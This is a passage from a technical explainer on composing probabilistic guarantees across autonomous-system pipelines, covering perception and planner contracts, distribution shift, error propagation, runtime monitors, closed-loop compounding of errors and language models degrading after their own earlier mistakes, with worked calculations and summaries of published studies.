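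But artificial errors need to resemble real ones. Real perception errors often persist from one moment to the next and get worse in the same conditions that make planning hard. If developers add a random error to each distance separately, they may test inputs that never occur and miss realistic combinations of errors. If a search finds no failures, the developers still need an argument that it covered the admissible set well enough.

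### Guarantees for a stated amount of shift

The planner's developers could also allow for the shift in the contract by promising a failure rate of at most κδ in any setting where no admissible input is more than κ times as likely as in their test. With δ = 0.059 and κ = 2, they would promise at least 88% success. An average contract without a shift allowance corresponds to κ = 1. As κ grows, the promise must cover distributions concentrated on ever smaller groups of inputs, and it approaches a pointwise contract.

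A wider allowance requires more testing. To claim a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, developers need about 300 independent test runs without a failure. If the claim must hold under a shift with κ = 5, they must show a test failure rate of at most 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 runs without a failure. A planner that fails on 0.5% of test inputs could meet the 1% limit but not the 0.2% limit.

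Training can also make a module resistant to shift, although measurements of that resistance are not guarantees. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) studies cars that receive the positions of distant road users by radio from other vehicles. These positions include the sender's error about its own location. The paper adds simulated errors to a public dataset and tests five recent forecasters.

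DeMo++, one of the best of the five forecasters, missed 12% of road users with clean data, meaning that all six of its predicted paths ended more than two metres from the true endpoint. With typical sensor errors, it missed 16%. When the positions sent by radio also had errors with a standard deviation of two metres, it missed 33%. The researchers retrained DeMo++ and the most sensitive of the five forecasters on data with radio errors of up to that size. Within the trained range, the miss rate and the average errors stayed below about 1.2 times their values on clean data, and at five metres, well outside the range, below about 1.5 times.

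These results describe random errors with one particular statistical form. Da Silva Martins and colleagues found that the form matters when they compared two kinds of artificial error for training. Without added errors, VISTA's best forecast was off by 1.56 metres on average. Training with a new random error at each moment reduced this to 0.92 metres, and training with errors that drifted over time, as a tracker's do, reduced it to 0.64 metres. A contract that specifies only "robust to position errors of two metres" therefore omits the errors' statistical form, which the engineer needs to know.

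A contract with a stated κ avoids this vagueness, but the engineer must show that the real shift stays within the limit. For a perception upgrade, perception's own test results can be enough. In the fog example, perception's success rate in fog rises from 0.80 to 0.98, while its overall success rate rises from 0.952 to 0.988. The share of foggy runs among its successes therefore grows by a factor of

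κ = (0.98 / 0.80) × (0.952 / 0.988) = 1.18.

The planner's contract then guarantees a conditional success rate of at least 1 − 1.18 × 0.059 = 0.931. Multiplying by 0.988 gives a lower bound of 0.919 on the joint success rate, just below the true value of 0.921. If the old perception module had never succeeded in fog, the first ratio would have a zero denominator, so no finite κ would cover the upgrade. The developers would then have to test the planner in fog before they could promise anything about it.

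## What happens when the upstream module fails, or only just succeeds?

A planner's conditional contract covers only the runs where perception succeeded. On the other runs, the car may still stop safely, for example if perception underestimates the distance and the car brakes too early. But if perception misses the vehicle ahead, the car probably hits it.

Earlier examples scored the planner against the distance it received. To count the runs that end well despite a perception failure, let S2 now mean that the car really stops short of the vehicle ahead. The law of total probability splits its success rate into two parts:

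P(S2) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) + P(not S1) × P(S2 | not S1).

Suppose perception succeeds on 95% of runs, and the car stops safely on 98% of those. Writing r for P(S2 | not S1), the recovery rate, gives

P(S2) = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × r = 0.931 + 0.05r.

The conditional contract puts no limit on r, so the car's success rate could be anywhere from 0.931 to 0.981. The chain-rule product is the lower end of this range.

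A recovery contract, which guarantees a minimum for r, narrows the range. If the car stops safely on at least 60% of the runs where perception failed, its overall success rate is at least 0.931 + 0.03 = 0.961. A planner that never failed when given correct distances would add only 0.019 to the original 0.931.

Recovery contracts are harder to write than ordinary ones because "perception failed" covers both an error slightly over the limit and a missed lorry. If perception misses the lorry and reports an empty road, the planner gets no signal to brake, so a pointwise recovery contract would guarantee almost nothing. An average recovery contract depends on how perception usually fails, so a new perception module that fails less often but more severely could lower r.

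### How often does an input error reach the output?

Hiller, Jhumka and Suri define a closely related measure in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software* (2001). A module's error permeability is the probability that an error in a given input causes an error in a given output. If the planner's permeability to perception failures is 0.4, its output is unaffected in 60% of the runs where perception fails. The recovery rate is then at least 0.6, provided the planner would have succeeded on those runs with a correct distance.

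The researchers estimated permeability by fault injection, deliberately corrupting a signal and recording what changes. They used software that controls a cable system for stopping aircraft on short runways. For each input signal, they simulated 25 combinations of aircraft mass and speed and flipped each of 16 bits at 10 moments, for a total of 4,000 injections. They counted an output as wrong if it differed from the output of the same run without the injected error.

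One path through the software runs from the sensor that measures the cable drum's rotation to the brake valve.

| Input | Output | Permeability |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-sensor pulses | Total pulse count | 0.480 |
| Total pulse count | Target pressure | 0.477 |
| Target pressure | Corrected pressure command | 0.884 |
| Corrected pressure command | Valve signal | 0.860 |

The product, 0.174, estimates how often an error in the sensor pulses reaches the valve along this path. Multiplying assumes that each module reacts to errors from the previous module as it does to injected bit flips. This is another hidden independence assumption, because a module may be unusually likely or unlikely to pass on the errors it receives from the previous one. Hiller and colleagues use the products mainly to rank paths and decide where to put error checks, which requires only that the products be in the right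 order.

Their later paper, *EPIC* (2004), describes further limits. Permeability doesn't depend on how often input errors occur, but it does depend on the module's workload and the type of error. The researchers corrupted one input at a time, and a module may behave differently when several inputs are wrong at once, as could happen in fog. Their measure leaves out errors that affect the physical system and return through its sensors. It can also overstate the danger, because it counts even harmless differences in the output as errors.

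### When a borderline success causes a failure

A yes-or-no success event doesn't record the size of the error. Suppose the distance estimate passes through a tracking module, which smooths it over time, and then a prediction module, which estimates where the vehicle ahead will be. Each of these two modules turns an input error of e metres into an output error of at most 1.5e + 0.2 metres. The error limit at every interface is 1 metre.

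| Perception error | Largest error after tracking | Largest error after prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 0.95 m |
| 0.30 m | 0.65 m | 1.18 m |
| 0.90 m | 1.55 m | 2.53 m |

A typical perception error of 0.2 metres stays within the limit throughout. An error of 0.9 metres also counts as a perception success, but tracking can increase it to 1.55 metres, which is a failure. This happens even though tracking amplifies the error no more than its design allows, because both interfaces use the same limit.

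To find suitable limits, start at the end and work backwards. The prediction module's output must be within 1 metre, so its input error must satisfy

1.5e + 0.2 ≤ 1, which gives e ≤ 0.533.

The tracking module's output therefore needs a limit of 0.533 metres, and the same calculation gives its input a limit of 0.222 metres. With a third module of this kind, perception's limit would be 0.015 metres. With a fourth, no limit would work, because even a perfect distance estimate could lead to a final error of 1.63 metres.

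If a module turns an error e into at most ae + b, the same limit T can apply to its input and output only if aT + b ≤ T. When b is positive, this requires a < 1 and T ≥ b / (1 − a). A module that amplifies errors needs a stricter limit on its input than on its output.

A test on perception's usual outputs may contain no borderline errors. If every perception error in the test is at most 0.2 metres, the pipeline passes every run, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't show that the final error may have been only 5 centimetres below the limit. If a cheaper camera raised the typical perception error to 0.25 metres, the final error could reach 1.06 metres on typical runs, even though perception would still be well within its own 1-metre limit.

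Testers can reveal such problems by recording the size of each error. Engineers can also redefine perception's success as an error of at most 0.222 metres. If perception achieves this on 92% of runs, the final error is within 1 metre on at least 92% of runs. Perception might score 95% under the looser definition, but the error formula would then guarantee nothing about the final result.

Worst-case limits can be too cautious when perception is accurate in some places and poor in others. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) divides the system's possible states into regions and gives each region its own error bound. By the union bound, ten such bounds all hold with at least 95% probability if each holds with 99.5% probability.

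A controller can also account for varying accuracy. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans the route and the controller together around a calibrated error bound. In one test, the planned route passed through an area where perception was more accurate, which reduced the uncertainty about the final position. On a small race car benchmark, the method was safe in 100% of cases, compared with 93% reported for an earlier method. The *VISION-SLS* guarantee holds only if the error bound is valid.

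### Deriving a module's requirement from the system goal

Engineers can also work backwards with probabilities. Suppose at most 3% of runs may end in failure, and the car fails on 2% of the runs where perception succeeds. Perception's success rate p must then satisfy

0.02p + (1 − r)(1 − p) ≤ 0.03.

Without a recovery contract, r could be zero, so perception must succeed on at least 99.0% of runs. With a contract that guarantees r is at least 0.6, a rate of 97.4% is enough, so perception can fail about two and a half times as often.

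Deglurkar and colleagues use the same idea with more than two categories. Within each situation, such as another car being close, they sort runs by the upstream module's error and the uncertainty it reports. For each category, they estimate how often the downstream modules produce an unacceptable result. They require the sum of these rates, weighted by how often each category occurs, to stay below a target, which limits how often the upstream module may fall into the worst categories.

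They applied this to a driving pipeline in which a forecaster predicts the movements of nearby road users. For each of 12,452 data points, they kept the forecast fixed and varied the reported uncertainty from 0 to 1. One planner kept further from other vehicles as the uncertainty rose. This reduced the failure rate when the score measured only distance to other road users, but increased it when the score also covered lane-keeping and progress towards the goal. A pipeline whose forecaster often reports high uncertainty could therefore meet a safety target but miss a target for good driving overall.

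Their other system warns pilots about vehicles on a runway. A detector gives each possible vehicle a confidence score, and a tracker uses the scores to decide whether the vehicle exists. The researchers compared three trackers. The simplest one's failure rate rose most sharply when the scores were badly calibrated, meaning that they didn't match how often the detections were correct. With either of the other two, which used the average and spread of recent scores, the system could meet its requirement with a worse-calibrated detector.

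These requirements depend on estimated failure rates for each category. As with the weather categories in the previous section, a new upstream module can change the mix of runs within a category and make the old rates wrong.

### Giving the planner a range of possible distances

A planner could handle borderline errors better if it had a bound on the error in the current estimate. A perception contract gives the estimates that perception may produce for each true state. This helps engineers verify a design, but while driving, the car has only the estimate. An inverse perception contract turns each estimate into a set of values that should contain the true one. For example, it might turn an estimated distance of 40 metres into a range from 34 to 43, and the planner could then brake as if the distance were 34.

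Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a neural network to produce such sets, in the form of ellipsoids, for a small drone that uses a camera to find its landing pad. The training penalized ellipsoids that missed the pad's true position. It also penalized large ellipsoids, because one that filled the room would always contain the pad without helping the drone locate it.

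The drone had to switch off its motors inside a box measuring 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres. If the ellipsoid was small enough to fit in the box, the drone landed. Otherwise, it flew to a new position and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 trials, while a version that acted on every estimate succeeded in only one.

The ellipsoids missed the true position on 0.19% of test measurements. But the drone acts only on measurements with small ellipsoids, and the miss rate among those can be higher than the average. If a tenth of the ellipsoids were small enough for landing, up to 1.9% of those could miss the true position.

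The sets also depended on the training conditions. The main source of error was a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the drone's position. When the researchers increased the delay beyond its training value, the miss rate rose to as much as 11.05%.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested a similar method on simulated cars that follow a lane and another vehicle. For each perception output, a neural network generates a set of possible true states, and the car acts as if the riskiest were true. The researchers proved that this keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

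The 54 test scenarios combined three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With real perception modules, all 45 scenarios in fog and rain ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of these safe, and those drives took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the remaining 12, the true state had fallen outside the set. On separate test data, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

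The correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one steering controller but only 6 of 15 with another, so engineers can't judge the correction from the perception module alone. The comparison doesn't isolate how well each controller copes with a wrong set, because the controller also affects what the camera sees.

### Relying on a monitor's approval

A conditional contract depends on whether perception succeeded, but the car can't check this directly because the true distance isn't available while driving. Engineers can measure perception's success in tests with surveyed distances, but in use the car usually has only a monitor that checks for signs that perception may be wrong.

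Suppose a monitor approves 98% of perception's successes and mistakenly approves 20% of its failures.

| In a thousand runs | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception succeeds | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Perception fails | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

Perception succeeded on 931 of the 941 approved runs, a probability of 0.989. If the planner still works on 98% of those successes, the car stops safely on at least 912 of the approved runs. We don't know whether it stops safely on the 10 approved runs where perception failed, so the success rate given approval is between 0.970 and 0.980. Using the 0.98 from the original contract could overstate it.

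The monitor helps because the car can do something else when it rejects an estimate. Suppose it then slows down and avoids a collision on 99% of the rejected runs. The overall success rate is at least

0.931 × 0.98 + 0.059 × 0.99 = 0.971,

compared with 0.931 without the monitor. The upper end of the range is still 0.981.

With a contract based on approval, engineers can estimate the success rate without knowing the true distances, because the car can record every approval and they can usually see whether the run ended safely. But that rate applies only to a particular combination of perception module, monitor and planner.

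The failures that the monitor misses may also be worse than average. If it rejects noisy estimates but approves a confident, false report of an empty road, the recovery rate among approved failures could be far below 0.6. A shared cause makes this more likely, as in the Tesla crashes where poor visibility affected both the driving system and the function meant to detect poor visibility.

Some assumptions are hard to monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that not every verified property can be checked directly during operation. A monitor also depends on the system correctly translating sensor data into the events it checks. If the system fails to detect a vehicle ahead, a rule about keeping a safe distance will appear to be satisfied.

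### Combining confidence from several monitors

A safety proof often depends on several assumptions. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) gave each assumption a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds. They calibrated the monitors so that, for example, an assumption would hold in about 80% of the cases where its monitor outputs 0.8. They then combined the estimates into one confidence that the safety proof applies.

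The simplest way to combine the estimates is to multiply them, which brings back an independence assumption. The paper treats the assumptions as independent once the combined confidence is known, and describes this as conservative unless they share a cause of violation. That warning applies when either assumption is enough for safety, as with a module and its backup. When safety needs both, as with two modules in series, the reverse is true, and multiplying is conservative if they share a cause of violation.

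Even with perfectly calibrated monitors and this form of independence, the product of the monitors' estimates can be overconfident. If two estimates multiply to x, each is at least x, because neither can exceed 1. Each assumption therefore holds with probability at least x, and both hold with probability at least x². At a combined confidence of 0.9, the guaranteed probability that both hold is only 0.81, and at 0.5 it is only 0.25.

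The researchers tested the method in simulations of an underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline and an underpowered car that had to build up speed to climb a hill. In each simulation, one monitor checked whether the system's state was within the range covered by the proof, and the other checked whether the system behaved as the model predicted.

The table shows how well each confidence predicted safety. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every safe case received a higher confidence than every unsafe one.

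| System | State monitor | Model monitor | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The product ranked cases better than either monitor alone, but its values were sometimes too high. When the researchers grouped the car's results by confidence level, the worst group's average confidence was 18 percentage points above its actual safety rate. Recalibrating the monitors to be more cautious removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle, but hardly changed it for the car. The car's model monitor became more cautious on average, but less so when it was at least 90% confident. A different formula avoided the car's overconfidence, but it had to be fitted to joint data from both monitors.

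The method works best when the recovery rate is low. After a violated assumption, only 18% of the car's runs reached the top in time, and only 6% of the underwater vehicle's runs stayed safe. Confidence in the assumptions was therefore a reasonable stand-in for confidence in safety. In a system that recovers from 60% of upstream failures, the same kind of monitor would raise many alarms on runs that end safely.

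In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues address the related question of whether a proof still applies in a new environment. They first build a model with a range for each probability of a perception error, and compute a minimum probability of safety that holds anywhere in those ranges. They then use data from the new environment to estimate the probability that its error rates fall within those ranges. If the model guarantees 95% safety and has a 90% chance of being valid in the new environment, the overall probability of safety is at least 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. As with a conditional contract, nothing is known about safety if the model is invalid.

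The researchers estimate validity separately for each group of similar states. For the whole system, they recommend using the median estimate rather than the lowest, which often reflects a group with very little data. But the median can stay high even if the model is wrong for almost half of the groups, including those where a perception error is most dangerous.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) compares calibrating a monitor's predictions before and after combining them, for monitors that check safety rules from camera images. Calibrating the basic predictions first lets engineers combine them into a wider range of rules. If they calibrate afterward, a safety margin calibrated for a single rule is never wider than one that covers a family of rules, but they must recalibrate it whenever the rule changes.

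## Do conditional guarantees hold when the pipeline runs in a loop?

In the braking example, a run was a single approach to another vehicle, with one verdict per module. While the car is driving, the pipeline runs many times a second, and the car's movement changes the next camera image.

The chain rule extends to this loop if we treat each step as a module:

P(no failure in T steps) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds | step 1 succeeded) × ...

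If every step fails with probability at most ε given any failure-free history, then all T steps succeed with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, this bound is 0.905. At ten steps per second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes, and over an hour the bound falls to 0.027.

The steps don't have to be independent. Suppose 1% of cars have a broken camera that fails at every step, and the other cars never fail. The first factor is 0.99 and every later factor is 1, so the success rate is 0.99 however long the drive is. But a single ε for all steps has to cover the worst one, so here it would be 0.01, and the formula would guarantee almost nothing over 1,000 steps.

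### Histories that the system creates

The bound must hold for the histories that the running system produces, because its own actions determine its later inputs. Suppose a lane-keeping system fails on one step in 10,000 when the car is near the centre of the lane, and on one in 100 when it is near the edge. Its developers test it on recordings of human drivers, who are near the edge 0.1% of the time. The measured failure rate is

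0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00011,

which predicts a success rate of 0.896 over 1,000 steps. When the system drives, it wanders more than a human does. If 5% of the cars that haven't yet failed are near the edge at any step, the failure rate is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595,

and the success rate over 1,000 steps is only 0.551. Drifting towards the edge doesn't count as a failure, so the drift is part of a failure-free history. The earlier bounds on shifted inputs apply at each step, but κ is already 50 here.

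### How one mistake can spoil the rest of a run

The classic analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a learner has error rate ε on the states the expert visits, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as εT².

To see why, suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner's error rate on the expert's states is ε at every step. Until its first mistake, the learner follows the expert's path, so the first mistake comes at step t with probability at most ε. After that, it may reach states that the expert never visited, where ε says nothing about its behaviour. In the worst case, it pays the full cost for the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding these up gives

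ε × (T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

If ε is only an average and the mistakes are concentrated at the start, the total can reach εT².

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, a learner that never recovers is off course for an average of 48 steps per run, compared with 0.1 for one that recovers immediately. Doubling T raises the first average almost fourfold, to 187, but only doubles the second, to 0.2.

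The standard remedy is to collect data on the learner's own states. In DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), the learner acts and the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action. The learner then trains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra loss is at most about uεT, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states. For u = 5, the bound in the example is 0.5. But if mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows as εT² again. Like the recovery rate in the previous section, u describes what happens after a failure.

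*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) refines this analysis for learners that train only on expert runs, by maximizing the probability they assign to the expert's actions. If the expert is deterministic and the learner uses one rule for all steps, the chance of any mistake in a run can fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert runs. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert is then proportional to T/n. This agrees with the older bound, because longer demonstrations contain more examples and so reduce ε. The T² growth appears when ε stays fixed as T increases.

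### Building a model of the loop from test images

Engineers can sometimes model the whole loop and calculate which states the system will reach. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image.

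The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test images and built confusion matrices, which show how often the network reports each value for each true value. This is the matrix for heading, where "straight" means within about 12 degrees of the centre line's direction.

| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
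| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A second matrix covers five bands of position. At each step, the model draws estimates of position and heading from the rows for the aircraft's true state. A fixed controller chooses to go straight, left or right, and a simple model of the aircraft gives the next state. The result is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Software can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the centre line.

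We can follow one path by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. Using the published matrices, the controller wrongly turns right with probability 0.266, mostly because TaxiNet reports a left heading. The aircraft is now right of the line and heading right. The controller turns right again with probability 0.037, which takes the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. This path alone therefore causes a failure within two decisions with probability

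0.266 × 0.037 = 0.010.

Unlike a test on recorded images, the model accounts for how one error leads to states where the next error is more dangerous. But it assumes that perception errors depend only on the current state, so it draws a new error at each step. If TaxiNet misreads the heading because of a shadow, it will probably misread the next image too. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their approach assumes the distribution of images stays fixed and the test images are independent draws from it. To simplify the model, they also treat position and heading errors as independent, and note that a single matrix for both would be more precise.

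Ignoring persistent errors can be unsafe when the system has several chances to avoid an accident. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 30% of images, and the car crashes only if the detector misses it in five images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. If the detector always misses 30% of obstacles and never misses the rest, the probability is 0.30.

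The same problem affects a safeguard in the TaxiNet model. A check on the network's internal activity accepts 82.1% of images, and TaxiNet is more accurate on those. If the check rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. With a limit of ten, the modeled chance of ten straight rejections is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. This calculation assumes that the rejections are independent, but ten pictures of the same taxiway in the same light could easily all be rejected for the same reason.

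### Allowing for uncertainty within each state

A confusion matrix also gives only estimated averages. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each estimate with a range. For an emergency-braking system whose chance of detecting an obstacle depends on distance, they divide the distances into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. By the union bound, all the intervals are correct at once with the chosen overall confidence.

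An interval for the average success rate in a bin can still exclude the rate at a particular distance. In the researchers' synthetic example, the detector succeeds 62% of the time at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres, so the bin's average of about 50% is about 12 points off at each end. They therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes within the bin. This turns each bin's average contract into a pointwise one, provided the curve doesn't understate the change.

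They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with a standard object detector. To build the model, they collected 181,000 observations from 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed 330 times. For every bin width, the method's range for the probability of safety contained the whole 95% confidence interval from these crash tests. An earlier method without confidence intervals missed it every time.

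However, the model still assumes that errors depend only on the current distance. The confidence intervals also assume that observations are independent, but each approach supplied about 360 consecutive ones, so the effective sample size may be much smaller than 181,000.

### Separate models for bright and dark conditions

Lighting conditions usually last for many steps, so poor lighting can cause a long series of errors. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images by brightness. The network's heading accuracy was 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones. The researchers built a separate model for each condition and joined them in blocks of 20 steps.

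The table gives the highest possible failure probability over two blocks if the aircraft starts centred and straight on at least 90% of runs.

| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model draws new lighting at every step, choosing bright or dark in proportion to the number of images of each. Its figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that stays in bright light and far too low for one that stays in the dark.

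For longer sequences, Watson and colleagues use a version of the chain rule that tracks the mix of states. They look for a condition on this mix such that, whenever it holds at the start of a block, the block fails with probability at most ε and the condition holds again among the runs that haven't failed. By repetition, the probability that at least one of k blocks fails is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

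Their small example has two states, with failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 per block. The condition is that neither state contains more than 70% of the surviving runs, and the model's transitions preserve it. The worst permitted mix gives

ε = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17.

The paper states a bound of 0.15 for this example, which is slightly too low. Without the condition, ε would have to be 0.2.

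For TaxiNet in bright light, the researchers found a condition with ε = 0.01, so the failure probability over 50 blocks, or 1,000 steps, is at most 0.395. If the lighting can change arbitrarily between blocks, ε is 0.306 and the bound reaches 0.768 after four blocks. These bounds are more useful when ε is zero. In a second study, the researchers proved that a simulated race car starting from suitable positions stays safe on straight sections of any length. When the track could also include left turns, ε rose to 0.74.

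The researchers warn that their models are highly simplified, so the probabilities are rough. Separate models also remove only the dependence caused by lighting. Within each condition, TaxiNet's errors still depend only on the aircraft's state.

### Bounding the errors of a whole run

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) avoids assumptions about how errors at different steps are related. Conformal prediction uses past errors to find a limit that a new error will stay within with a chosen probability. The paper's method divides the possible states into regions, as in the earlier work on region-by-region bounds. For each region, it records the largest perception error in each calibration run and sets a limit that most runs stay within. Each run supplies one number per region,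 so the guarantee holds even if errors persist within a run.

Alternatively, setting a separate limit for each step and combining the limits with the union bound requires a lot of data. To cover 90 steps with 95% confidence, each limit would have to hold with probability 0.99944. Conformal prediction needs at least 1,799 calibration runs to give a finite limit at that level.

After setting the limits, Geng and colleagues calculate every state the system could reach if all errors stayed within those limits. If none of those states is unsafe, the system is safe over the whole run with at least the chosen probability. They tested this on the underpowered car that must climb a hill, using blurred camera images. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 to test them.

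| Method | Total width of reachable sets | Test runs within the limits | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions, fixed confidence | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Seven regions, fixed confidence | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Best method with limits that vary by time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

Seven regions gave the most useful result because narrower sets make safety easier to prove, but the calculation took five times as long as the time-based method.

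The calibration runs must come from the same controller and environment that the guarantee covers. Even if the error distribution in each state stays the same, a different controller may keep the car in a difficult region longer. This makes at least one large perception error there more likely, so the old limit for the region may no longer hold.

### Checking a model in a new environment

Peper and colleagues tested whether their method for combining safety with model validity, described in the previous section, can detect an environment where the old model no longer applies. They simulated an agent that had to reach a target using noisy estimates of its position. They built the model from 200 estimates in each of 576 small areas, then collected 1,000 runs in each test environment.

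In four environments with no shift, the agent always succeeded, and the method's confidence that the model applied was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten others, the researchers added a constant error of 2.45 to 3.00 units to the estimates. The agent's success rate there ranged from 50.5% down to 2.5%, and the method's confidence was 0.0000 in all ten.

The separation is perfect, but it covers only extreme cases. The researchers left out environments with smaller shifts because they couldn't clearly classify them as inside or outside the model. The confidence figures are also medians, which the paper's theorem doesn't cover, so multiplying 0.65 by the model's minimum safety of 0.58 would not give a guarantee. The product would be only 0.38, even though the system succeeded on every run.

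### When a new plan changes other people's behaviour

Changing a car's plan can also change how people respond to the car. Suppose a car stays far from a pedestrian because its predictions of the pedestrian's path are uncertain. Tests show that the predictions are accurate, so the engineers let the car pass closer. The pedestrian now steps aside, and the predictions become less accurate.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, adjust the safety margin for this reaction before deploying each new plan. They measure the error limit q under the current plan, then add the most that the new plan could increase the errors. If the current margin is r and κ is now the largest possible change in the error limit per metre of change in the margin, the new margin r' must satisfy

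r' ≥ q + κ × |r' − r|.

When q is smaller than r and κ is less than 1, the smallest solution is

r' = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In a simulation with drones, the initial margin was 8 metres, κ was 0.6, and tests under the first plan gave q = 1.31. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres. Setting the margin to 1.31 immediately would have meant assuming that the other drones wouldn't react. After several updates, the margin settled at about 1 metre.

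The researchers compared this with simpler rules in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The target was for the pedestrian's path to stay within the predicted region on at least 90% of runs. When the car recalibrated after each change of plan without allowing for the pedestrian's reaction, this rate fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered once the plan stopped changing. Calibrating only once also brought the rate close to zero. With the adjustment, the rate stayed at or above the target throughout, and the margin settled at about 0.78 metres.

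In the drone simulation, recalibration without the adjustment caused no such collapse, and no collisions occurred under any of the rules. The other drones had learned their behaviour alongside agents that avoid collisions, so it changed little when the plan changed.

The guarantee depends on a limit to how strongly others react, which may be hard to establish for real pedestrians. The first margin must also be safe before any data arrive. Each calibration has up to a 5% chance of giving an invalid limit. Because each round collects fresh data, the chain rule over time applies to the calibrations, so all 20 rounds are valid with probability at least 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

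### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model working on a long task also creates its own later inputs, since its previous answers stay in the text it reads. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn, the model received new words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning, so failures came from carrying out the steps.

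The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. This resembles scoring the planner against the distance it received. Accuracy fell as the task went on, which the longer text alone could have caused. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers inserted artificial histories with different shares of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models without a reasoning mode also showed this effect.

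Models that reasoned before each answer had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in the history. This may be because they worked out each turn afresh instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers.

Self-conditioning doesn't affect the chance of a perfect run, because the chain rule uses only histories without errors. Suppose a model succeeds on 99% of turns after a clean history and on 90% after any mistake. It completes 100 turns perfectly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, and changing the 90% would not change this. But it makes an average of 4.3 mistakes per run, compared with 1 if its success rate stayed at 99%, so self-conditioning matters when a task can tolerate a few errors.

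An engineer who pools all the turns can also get the wrong estimate. The model's average accuracy in this example is 95.7%, and 0.957¹⁰⁰ is about 0.01, far below the true probability of 0.37. Using accuracy on the first turn can overestimate the probability, because it leaves out the effect of a long history. The chain rule requires the accuracy at each turn given that every earlier turn was correct.

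## Is composing conditional contracts better than testing the whole pipeline?

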